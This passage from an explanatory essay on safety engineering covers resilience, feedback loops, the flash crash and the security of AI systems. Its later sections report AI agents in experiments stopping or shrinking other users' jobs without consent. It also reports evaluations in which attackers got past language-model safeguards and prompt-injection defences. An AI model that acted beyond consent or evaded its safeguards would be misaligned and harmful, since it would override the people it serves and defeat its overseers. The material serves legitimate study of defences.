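Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, thinks safety engineers pay too much attention to failures like these. In the usual view, which he calls Safety-I, a system is safe if as little as possible goes wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. He argues that most work goes well because people constantly adjust it to circumstances that no procedure covers. He therefore wants investigators to study ordinary successes too, and to ask how well an organisation can respond to events, monitor what is happening, anticipate trouble and learn from experience.

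An investigator with this outlook would want to know how Waymo's cars got across 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, and whether the cars that crossed without help differed from those that asked for it. This might be more useful than a list of the places where cars got stuck. The investigator would also give Waymo a mixed assessment as an organisation, because it anticipated the November storm and learned from the power cut but responded slowly both times.

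David Woods, who helped found resilience engineering with Hollnagel, starts from the fact that every system has limits. Designers can extend those limits, but surprises will still occur near and beyond them. A brittle system collapses suddenly just past its limits. Woods calls the opposite "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch when events exceed what the system was built to handle. It differs from graceful degradation, an orderly loss of performance, because the system draws on extra capacity, such as staff from another shift or help from a neighbour.

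Woods's main warning sign is saturation, when a unit is about to run out of capacity to respond. A well-run organisation notices its spare capacity shrinking and brings in help before none is left. Waymo's remote assistance was brittle in this sense because a queue can grow from negligible to unmanageable within minutes. At the March hearing, the company said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide and could bring in more operators when demand rose, but it evidently didn't do so fast enough on the night of the power cut.

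Some of the extra capacity came from the city. First responders moved at least two of the cars, and officials complained at the hearing that their crews were becoming "default roadside assistance". A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, describes first responders in San Francisco and Austin as effectively subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles. Someone looking only at Waymo might conclude that it recovered well and overlook the firefighters who were unavailable for other work.

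### Measuring the ability to cope

Many safety engineers find these ideas too vague. People call a crew's improvisation resilience if the crew survives and rule-breaking if it dies. The crews who filled the *Herald of Free Enterprise*'s ballast tanks to suit the ramp at Zeebrugge made the kind of adjustment that Hollnagel says makes everyday work succeed, and it contributed to the disaster. Hollnagel accepts that the same kinds of adjustment lie behind successes and failures. But then someone has to show beforehand which adjustments are dangerous, rather than just observe that people adapt. Leveson has also objected that Safety-I is a caricature, because safety engineers have long designed systems to work well and not merely investigated accidents.

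One way to make resilience measurable is to add up the performance lost during a disturbance. If Q(t) is the share of normal performance that a system delivers at time t, the loss is

L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt,

taken from the start of the disturbance until full recovery. A taxi firm that runs half its cars for ten hours loses the equivalent of five hours of normal service, and one that shuts down completely for ten hours loses ten. But this makes Waymo's decision to stop before the second November storm look like a failure. If Q instead measures how quickly ambulances reach their patients, the same decision looks wise. Anyone who calls a system resilient therefore has to specify whose performance counts.

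L describes only a disturbance that has already happened, so a short recovery from a power cut is weak evidence about an earthquake, which could break roads and telephone networks at the same time. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. The Stanford commentary speculates that the cars couldn't have received remote assistance if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications.

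Engineers can remove a resource that a system depends on and see what happens, without having to stage an earthquake or guess what else might remove it. Netflix became known for doing this with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours. Waymo could disconnect a hundred cars from the network on a test site and count how many park without blocking a lane. It could also send its remote staff a thousand simulated requests at once. The emergency line for first responders is even easier to test, because an inspector can call it during a storm. KQED reports that, from 1 July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

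Such drills measure particular capacities, so they can't show that a firm would cope with everything. But they produce results before a disaster, which answers much of the complaint about hindsight. Decisions should also be judged by what people knew when they made them. If the second storm had missed San Francisco, stopping the taxis would have looked overcautious, though it would have been just as reasonable given the forecast.

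### Limiting how much can go wrong

People can also limit the possible damage without predicting its cause or relying on anyone's skill in an emergency. If a system can affect at most N people or accounts and cost each at most m, the total loss can't exceed N × m. For example, an agent with access to a single account that holds $500 can lose at most $500, whether through a bug or a fraudulent e-mail, as long as the account has no overdraft and the agent can't give itself access to other accounts.

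Reversibility lowers m. An owner who can cancel a payment or restore a file loses only the time and effort it takes, provided someone notices before the payment clears or the file is permanently deleted. Other actions can't be undone, such as making a secret public or releasing a model that thousands of people then download. A cautious firm might therefore let its agent draft emails freely but require a person's approval to send them.

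Staged release keeps N small at first and raises it as evidence accumulates. Waymo expands this way, with trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The 3/n rule helps determine how large the next stage can reasonably be. After n clean trips, another m trips should bring fewer than 3m/n failures on average. A firm with 1,000 clean trips that adds 1,000 more should therefore expect fewer than 3 failures. If it adds 100,000, it can only put the expected number below 300.

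This calculation assumes that later trips resemble earlier ones, but some dangers grow with the size of the release. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and they became a problem only once a large fleet needed answers at the same time. A firm can't detect such a problem in a small first stage unless it also scales down the support, for example by giving ten cars a fraction of one operator's time.

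Limiting exposure also has a downside, because people lose the benefits of a system that isn't running. The Stanford commentary lists mass dependence on automated vehicles among the things emergency plans should cover. Waymo could stop its taxis before the November storm with little harm because residents had other ways of getting around and the city was asking them to avoid unnecessary travel. If most of them had given up their cars and then been ordered to evacuate, suspending the service would have stranded many of them.

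## Safe parts and unsafe wholes in complex adaptive systems

Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut arose because many cars sent requests for help at once, so no test of a single car could have revealed it. Similar problems can occur wherever systems affect one another, as AI systems increasingly do.

### Complexity, emergence and coupling

A complex adaptive system, such as a market, a city or an ant colony, consists of many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact "in a non-simple way", so that it is hard to infer the properties of the whole from those of the parts. Researchers call such properties emergent. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway even though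 every car in it moves forwards.

Feedback occurs when a part's output affects other parts and, through them, its own later input. Parts are tightly coupled when they are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A factory that relies on a delivery of components every two hours is tightly coupled to its suppliers, and keeping a month's stock would loosen that coupling. Kolt and colleagues give an example with both features, in which power cuts cause internet outages that cause further power cuts.

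Complexity is different from chaos. The multiply-by-ten rule is chaotic but has no interacting parts, and a market with thousands of traders can have steady prices for months. A Lyapunov exponent also describes a system with a fixed rule, whereas the parts of a complex adaptive system can change their rules.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book. According to *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), used copies started at $35.54, but new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen watched the prices and found a pattern (The Register, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

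Both rules made commercial sense. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath's program was designed to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. If the other seller's price had stayed at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and both prices would have stayed there. Anyone who tested either program against fixed prices would have found nothing wrong.

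Together, the two rules multiply the price in each round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27%. After ten rounds the price is 1.268¹⁰, or nearly 11, times what it was. Ten rounds are in fact what it takes to get from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 to $23,698,655.93, the peak that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports for 18 April. If the loop had started at $100, it would have needed about 42 rounds, or six weeks, to reach the price the laboratory first saw. AskWoody reports that profnath's price fell to $106.23 on 19 April, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

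Anyone who knew the two multipliers could have forecast the prices weeks ahead, so a combination of harmless parts can go wrong even when its behavior is predictable.

Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round a loop multiplies a change. A gain below one makes a disturbance die away, while a gain above one makes it grow until something outside the loop stops it or the gain changes. With profnath's rule fixed, any mark-up by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices rise. In a loop of ten sellers, each charging 3% more than the one before, prices would rise by 34% a round, although none of the sellers' rules looks extreme.

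Someone who saw both booksellers' pricing rules could have found the problem by multiplying two numbers, but presumably nobody saw both. Either seller could still have prevented the absurd prices by setting a maximum, without knowing anything about the other's program.

### Perrow's argument that accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents. The argument, prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, runs roughly as follows:

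1. Every part of a large system fails occasionally, including its valves, its software and its staff.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators do not understand at first.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread before the operators can work out what is happening.
4. Extra safety devices add parts, and so create new combinations.
5. So, given enough time, a complex and tightly coupled system will have a serious accident, however well people do their jobs.

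The second premise is plausible for any large plant because engineers can't study every combination of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

The fourth premise is too strong, because a good design can remove combinations even though safety devices add them. *System safety* (2018) describes storing radioactive solutions in containers that cannot be brought close together, which makes an accidental chain reaction virtually impossible.

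The conclusion also depends heavily on "given enough time". If the chance of a serious accident is p each year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, which approaches 1 as t grows for any p above zero. If p is 1 in 100, the chance over a century is 63%. If p is 1 in 10 million, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and the plant will almost certainly close before it has a serious accident. A regulator needs to know p, but Perrow's premises don't determine it.

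Critics also complain that the theory is hard to refute. If a plant runs for fifty years without a serious accident, a defender can say that it was less tightly coupled than it seemed, or that fifty years was not long enough. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticize both Perrow's theory and the main rival school for using ambiguous key concepts and confusing reliability with safety.

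That rival school studies "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a description of them as complex systems that did risky work under time pressure and "in the best cases were nearly error free". They had different lines of authority for normal operations, busy periods and emergencies. Their record is evidence against the claim that accidents are inevitable, although the researchers deliberately picked organisations that had done well. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft miles apart, so a problem with one rarely spreads to another within seconds. The controllers' success may therefore be partly due to loose coupling, as Perrow's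 theory would predict.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object on different grounds in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that people usually knew of the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but social, political or economic reasons kept them from acting. These disasters are commonly seen as freak accidents that nobody could have foreseen, yet some people working on the shuttle knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. This suggests that organisations could prevent many accidents that look inevitable. But judging how useful such warnings are also requires counting the warnings about failures that never happened.

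### Safety as a set of constraints

Leveson agrees with Perrow that safety is an emergent property but doesn't conclude that accidents are inevitable. In the trade magazine Control, Leveson observes that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed" and recommends treating safety as a problem of control.

In Leveson's method, engineers first decide which losses matter and which states of the whole system could lead to them. They turn each of these hazards into a constraint, then ask who or what enforces it, what information the enforcer needs, and how its action could come too late or stop too soon. The chemical reactor's program met its specification but violated an obvious constraint on the whole plant, that cooling must keep up with the reaction. For the booksellers, the constraint might be that no price may rise tenfold without a person's approval. Each seller could enforce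 this on its own prices, and Amazon could enforce it on everyone's.

The method works only if someone recognises the hazard in time to write a constraint against it, and someone has the authority to enforce that constraint. In many markets, and in much of the internet, nobody has authority over the whole system.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded. The official account is *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), describes several contributors to the crash.

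At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade very fast and seldom hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts and soon resold many of them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds at about 2:45, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

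*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop between volume and selling. As a toy model, suppose each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading, including resales, within a minute. The program then sells 9% of that volume in the next minute, so the loop gain is 0.09k. If k is 5, the gain is 0.45 and sales settle at a steady rate. If k is above about 11, the gain exceeds one and sales keep accelerating. A program that is harmless in a calm market could therefore become dangerous when traders start passing contracts back and forth.

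The same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using manual trading and several programs, some of which took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose, even though the company's program kept selling until about 2:51. Its selling alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash.

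A separate crisis hit individual shares. Many firms' trading systems pause automatically when prices move too far, so that people can check what is happening. This is a sensible fallback for one firm, but so many firms paused or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders then went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at, from one cent to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. In the futures market, by contrast, a pause that applied to the whole market helped it recover.

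Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, so a regulator who checked whether they were behaving normally would have found that they were. An earlier version of the study concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but did make prices more volatile.

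The crash fits Perrow's description well, since the trouble came from interactions and spread within seconds. But the five-second pause suggests that people can loosen tight coupling quite easily. Regulators soon introduced a five-minute trading pause for any major share whose price moves by 10% within five minutes. This is a constraint on the market in Leveson's sense, and it works without anyone having to predict which programs will interact badly.

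### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested how the arrangement of AI agents affects their decisions. They invented 5,760 loan applications and gave four copies of a language model the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. The agents considered each application one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided. Only the agents' order changed between runs.

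| Model | Orders tried | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The paper gives narrower ranges elsewhere for the two Llama models, so the exact figures are uncertain. In either set of figures, applicants' chances depended heavily on which agent spoke first, though every agent had the same instructions throughout.

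In another arrangement, the four agents judged each application separately and a fifth combined their views. With the smallest model, this system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. Because it approved almost everyone, its approval rates for different ethnic groups were nearly equal, so it would pass a fairness test even though it would be useless to a lender.

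Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the structure of interaction and not on the size or alignment of the models. Their results support the claim about structure, but not the claim about size and alignment. With the larger Llama model, the gap between the best and worst orders shrank from 59 percentage points to about 22. That model also still distinguished good risks from bad when a fifth agent combined the votes. The effect of order is also not very surprising when the agents have different priorities. All three models are old by the standards of 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

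In *Worse Together*, published in October 2026, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen tested much newer models. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several people need the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared one agent serving everyone with a team of agents that each served one person and could message each other. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot got a new one.

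| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The causes varied. In the computing budget tests, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

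In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and booked trips, and one user had a particular request. The agent that completed the order was sent this request in at least 94% of runs, but had it available at checkout in only 47–67%. Here a constraint on the whole system worked better than leaving the agents to coordinate. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed Opus 5 runs unchanged, 45.5% honoured the request, compared with 73.1% when they blocked agents from checking out until they had read all their messages.

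Better instructions to each agent also helped. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent's success was 84.3%. This is further evidence against the claim that only the structure matters.

The study mostly measured how useful the agents were rather than how much harm they did, although some scenarios involved safety, such as one in which a user had to eat early because of medication. The single agent had an advantage because it received everyone's requests directly. The study also didn't compare the agents with teams of people, who sometimes act without reading their messages too.

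These experiments, like the booksellers' case, show that safe parts don't always make a safe whole, and that capable models can fail to coordinate on ordinary tasks. They don't show how often such failures happen in real use, or that the safety of the parts never carries over to the whole. For example, a fixed limit on what each agent can lose also limits the group's total loss, however the agents interact. But having each agent charge a sensible price doesn't guarantee sensible prices across the group if each agent judges what is sensible by what the others charge.

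### How a release changes the conditions

Once a firm releases a system, customers, bystanders and rival firms adjust to it. Their adjustments change how common each condition c is, so P(c) in the earlier formula for overall risk, R = Σ P(c) · r(c), depends partly on the system itself.

Suppose some cyclists cut in front of driverless taxis because they have learned to expect the taxis to give way. The taxi firm improves its software and halves the chance of a collision each time a cyclist cuts in. If cyclists notice and cut in three times as often, these collisions rise by half, even though the new software is better in every situation the firm tested.

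A navigation app can make its own advice wrong in the same way. Suppose a main road always takes 20 minutes, and a side street takes 12 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars that use it. The app's makers test the side street with 10 cars and correctly find that it saves nearly 8 minutes. After the app's release, 1,000 drivers follow its advice, and the side street takes 32 minutes. If drivers keep switching to the faster route, about 400 eventually use the side street. Both routes then take 20 minutes, so nobody saves any time.

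Kolt and colleagues use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. One of their examples is software that estimates house prices. The estimates can affect what buyers pay, and those sales then affect later estimates. Whether errors grow depends again on the loop gain. If an estimate that is $10,000 too high raises the sale price by $3,000, and the next model learns from that sale, the error shrinks to $3,000, then $900. If it instead raises the sale price by $11,000, the error grows by 10% with each retraining. Engineers often respond to distribution shift by retraining a model on recent data, but here retraining is part of the feedback loop.

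People adapt to safeguards as well. During the flash crash, some trading firms worried that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades but not others. A firm that had bought in one market and sold in another could be left with only half of the deal. The official report lists this risk among the factors firms weighed in deciding whether to keep trading. The power to cancel absurd trades protects investors, but uncertainty about its use may have driven buyers away when they were most needed.

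Adaptation can also make a system safer, for example if drivers learn how a taxi brakes and leave it more room. But attackers adapt by looking for the conditions in which a system fails.

### Testing the whole

Testing systems together can reveal problems that separate tests miss. If someone had run the two booksellers' programs against each other, they would have seen the price rise in the first round. Engineers can raise one input by 1%, let the change go round the feedback loop, and measure whether it comes back larger or smaller. They should repeat this under stress, because a loop like the one in the flash crash may amplify changes only when trading is frantic.

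Such tests still cover only a small share of the possibilities. Bajaj and colleagues want evaluators to vary the order in which agents act, but the number of possible orders grows from 24 with four agents to 3,628,800 with ten. The computation required is another obstacle, since running Paliskara and colleagues' 74 public scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents involves processing about 3.4 billion tokens.

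Interaction also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but a thousand taxis that share streets and remote staff are not independent. To estimate how often the whole fleet gets stuck, the firm should count evenings rather than trips. After 300 evenings without a fleet-wide failure, it can conclude only that such failures probably happen on fewer than 1 evening in 100, even if the taxis made three million trips in that time.

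Often nobody can test the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings for AI agents. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. Only an organisation that controls every agent can test the complete system on its own authority. In the other two settings, failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply. A firm can still test its agent against a variety of stand-ins for the others and give it limits that hold whatever the others do, such as a maximum price. The owner of a shared platform can do more, such as adding short pauses or requiring agents to read their messages before they act.

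No test before release can include people's real response to the release. Releasing a system in stages helps if that response builds gradually. The makers of the navigation app would see the side street take 14 minutes with 100 cars and 16 with 200, and could stop recommending it to more drivers. A staged release is much less likely to reveal a feedback loop whose gain exceeds one only in a panic, since every stage may happen in calm conditions.

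## Security, where an opponent chooses the conditions

Security means protecting a system against people who try to make it fail. Most of the reasoning so far assumes there are no such people. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard whenever it sees traffic cones in a particular pattern. Road crews will rarely produce that pattern by chance, so the firm might reasonably accept the risk. But anyone who discovers the pattern can set out cones that way every night.

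### Drawing the line

Engineers often distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) calls an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm and secure if it withstands intentional attacks. The paper's example is a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. A common 32-bit checksum misses only about 1 in 4 billion randomly garbled messages, but a forger can get past it every time by calculating a new checksum for the altered text. To detect forgeries, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

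Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, also distinguish safety, which typically concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns harm that outsiders do to the system.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, a paper from November on how AI developers and lawmakers define safety, draws the line on three other counts:

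| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against | the risk that society tolerates | a policy that the system's owner writes |
| Covers | the whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse | the boundaries in the policy, often around one component |
| Stopping point | when the remaining risk is tolerable, subject to review | none against an opponent who adapts, so the owner decides what is good enough |

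In Singhal's example, a gun in a safe that only its owner can open is secure, while a society in which nobody fires guns at people is safe. Singhal attributes that safety to laws, training and norms rather than to the lock.

Singhal concludes that the "safety frameworks" AI developers publish are about security, because the developers set the thresholds themselves and check whether a model stays within them. Singhal anticipates the objection that the frameworks also assess risks in deployment, and answers that the developer still decides which of those risks are tolerable. The complaint about who decides is fair, but it doesn't show that the frameworks are about security rather than safety. A car maker that chose its own acceptable crash rate would still be making a judgement about safety, though perhaps a self-serving one. Singhal offers the three counts as contrasts rather than fixed boundaries,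 and accepts that engineers can secure a whole system.

### An accident that people repeat on purpose

The case of the taxi and the cones is hard to classify on either account. Imagine that a road crew accidentally leaves cones in the fatal pattern, a taxi stops suddenly on a fast road, and a van hits it from behind. A video of the crash spreads. Teenagers copy the pattern for fun, and a month later thieves use it to stop taxis and rob the passengers.

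If failures are sorted by intent, the crash is a safety failure and the robbery is a security failure. The teenagers' case falls in between, in what Qi and colleagues call a gray area. Their example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose failure they connect with users who provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement. Lin and colleagues accept that a flaw can be both a safety and a security problem, since a predictable weakness can attract attackers and a hijacked car can crash. The cones show that one flaw can be given several labels within a month, even though a single repair would deal with every case.

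Singhal's counts give a different result. International guidance on safety includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, so once the video has spread, the pranks and probably the robberies count as safety matters too. Whether the robbery also breaches security depends on the firm's policy. If the policy protects only the car's computers and data, thieves who put cones on a public road have not breached security. This result is awkward for the definition, though it may be a good reason to criticize the policy.

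Intent is the more useful test for estimating risk because it determines what evidence applies. Before the video, how often the pattern appeared depended on road crews, so the firm could estimate it from past roadworks. Afterwards it depends on how many people want to stop a taxi, and the old records are little help. Thieves, unlike road crews, might also look for another pattern if the firm fixes this one.

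Whether a problem is labelled as safety or security can also have legal and practical consequences. Qi and colleagues write that an American company that built no safeguards could be liable for harm its model causes, but one that followed best practice might not be if users deliberately bypassed the safeguards. They also write that the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, although rules on safety risks already existed. The distinction is harder to make in international agreements because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security.

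### The average and the worst case

The earlier formula for overall risk, R = Σ P(c) · r(c), weights the failure rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs. An opponent can make the worst condition occur whenever it suits them. The relevant figure is then

W = max r(c), over every condition c that the opponent can bring about.

R and W can rank two systems in opposite orders. For example, two filters might be designed to stop a chatbot from revealing customers' card numbers. One fails at random on 1 request in 1,000, whatever the request. The other fails on only 1 request in a million, but always on the same requests.

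| Filter | Failure rate on ordinary requests | Failure rate on the opponent's best request |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at random | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails on fixed requests | 1 in a million | every time |

The second filter is a thousand times better for ordinary use. But if an opponent knows one of the failing requests and can make one attempt a day, the first filter fails about once in three years and the second fails every day. Neither gives much protection against someone who can make thousands of attempts a minute.

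Qi and colleagues describe the same contrast. Safety researchers usually try to minimise the average loss, while security researchers try to minimise the largest loss an opponent can cause. Security researchers therefore tend to think much less of a defence once anyone has found one way past it. Qi and colleagues add that such a defence can still prevent many accidents, as the second filter would.

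### Finding one input in a million

If one input in a million makes a system fail, the chance that n independent random tries include at least one such input is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

If one input in a million causes a failure, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding one, so a firm that runs that many will almost certainly see no failures. The chance rises to about 63% for a million tries and about 95% for 3 million. Ordinary customers who together make 1,000 requests a day would hit a failing input about once in three years. A program that sends ten requests a second would make a million tries in 28 hours.

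Opponents need far fewer attempts if they get some sign of how close they are. A lock with six wheels of ten digits has a million combinations, and someone guessing blindly without repeats would need about 500,000 attempts on average. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, they need at most 60 attempts. Once they have the combination, they can open the lock every time and share the combination with others.

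Anderson's 2001 paper on the economics of security, *Why Information Security is Hard*, applies similar arithmetic to software. In its example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, 10,000 times as long, finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't match the stated hours. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's lecture slides *Security economics* use the same example with the smaller figures.)

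This depends on there being far more bugs than anyone can find. Anderson suggests that a single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs, or that programmers might make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. Proofs like those Claude wrote for software libraries can also help, because a proof about every input covers the ones an opponent would pick, as long as the computer behaves as the proof assumes.

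AI could also change the outcome by making testing cheaper. If both sides could test a thousand times as much, Anderson's attacker would find about 1,000 bugs, but the defender would find all but about 45 of the million. The attacker would then have less than a 5% chance of finding a bug the defender had missed. But this assumes the defender repairs every bug it finds and customers install the repairs before the attacker strikes.

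### What a certificate covers

Ordinary robustness figures describe how well a system copes with changes somebody has tried. Certified robustness is a proof that the system's answer stays the same under every change up to a stated size. For an input x and a limit ε, it means that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The proof covers the worst case within the limit, so an opponent who stays inside it can't change the answer, however clever they are.

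Similar proofs exist for training data, which an opponent might corrupt by planting false examples. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes these proofs as limiting the damage that a fixed amount of corruption can do. In a simple version, engineers assign every example to one of 100 groups, train a separate model on each group, and have the models vote on whether a picture shows a stop sign. If the vote is 80 to 20, an opponent who plants 29 examples can change at most 29 votes, so the original answer still wins by at least 51 to 49, whatever those examples contain. With 30 planted examples the vote could be tied, and the guarantee no longer holds.

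A certificate covers only the kinds of change it specifies. A certificate against planted examples doesn't cover a sticker on a street sign. One for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover it either, because a sticker changes a few pixels a great deal. That certificate also wouldn't help against the thieves, who put physical cones on the road. Engineers can't solve this by choosing a huge ε, because a large enough change turns a picture of a stop sign into a picture of something else, and "stop sign" would then be the wrong answer.

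Most defences for language models have no such certificate. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found that defences that had withstood a fixed set of attacks failed against opponents who adapted their attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) both report this result.

### Cost, delay and limited damage

The word "secure" is useful even if no such system can withstand every attack. David LeBlanc argues in Microsoft's *You don't have to be faster than the bear* that engineering allows for failure, and that nobody tries to build an aircraft that cannot possibly fall out of the sky. Similarly, people who buy a safe know it won't resist a skilled burglar with tools for ever, so they want to know how many minutes it will last.

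One way to measure an AI model's security is by how much it would cost to get past its safeguards. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way of doing this for four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000, but they warned that this was "not a certificate of safety". The estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert might spend less.

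A price of $14,000 would deter someone who hoped to make $1,000, but not a government or a well-funded terrorist group. An attacker who can get the same help from any of several models will choose the cheapest, so one firm's strong safeguards may do little to protect the public as long as another model costs $58 to break. If a method works on many victims, it has to be expensive compared with the total gain from all of them. For example, if a bank limits each account's loss to $500, an attack that costs $2,000 would lose money against one account but could take up to $500,000 from a thousand.

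Safeguards can also be measured by how long they delay an attacker. A UK government press release from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. AISI's own *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the improvement was limited to certain models and categories of request.

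Slowing an attack helps only if someone uses the extra time to stop it. A firm that reviews suspicious accounts every two hours would probably miss an attack that takes ten minutes. If the attack took 40 times as long, nearly seven hours, the firm would have about three chances to stop it, provided the failed attempts looked suspicious.

Firms can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for instance by capping the money an agent can access, as long as the attacker can't lift the cap. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* supports putting such limits outside the model. In its tests, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in ordinary program code never did. Like a proof, such a check needs an exact specification, which is easier to write for a check that looks for a password than for one that looks for bad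 advice.

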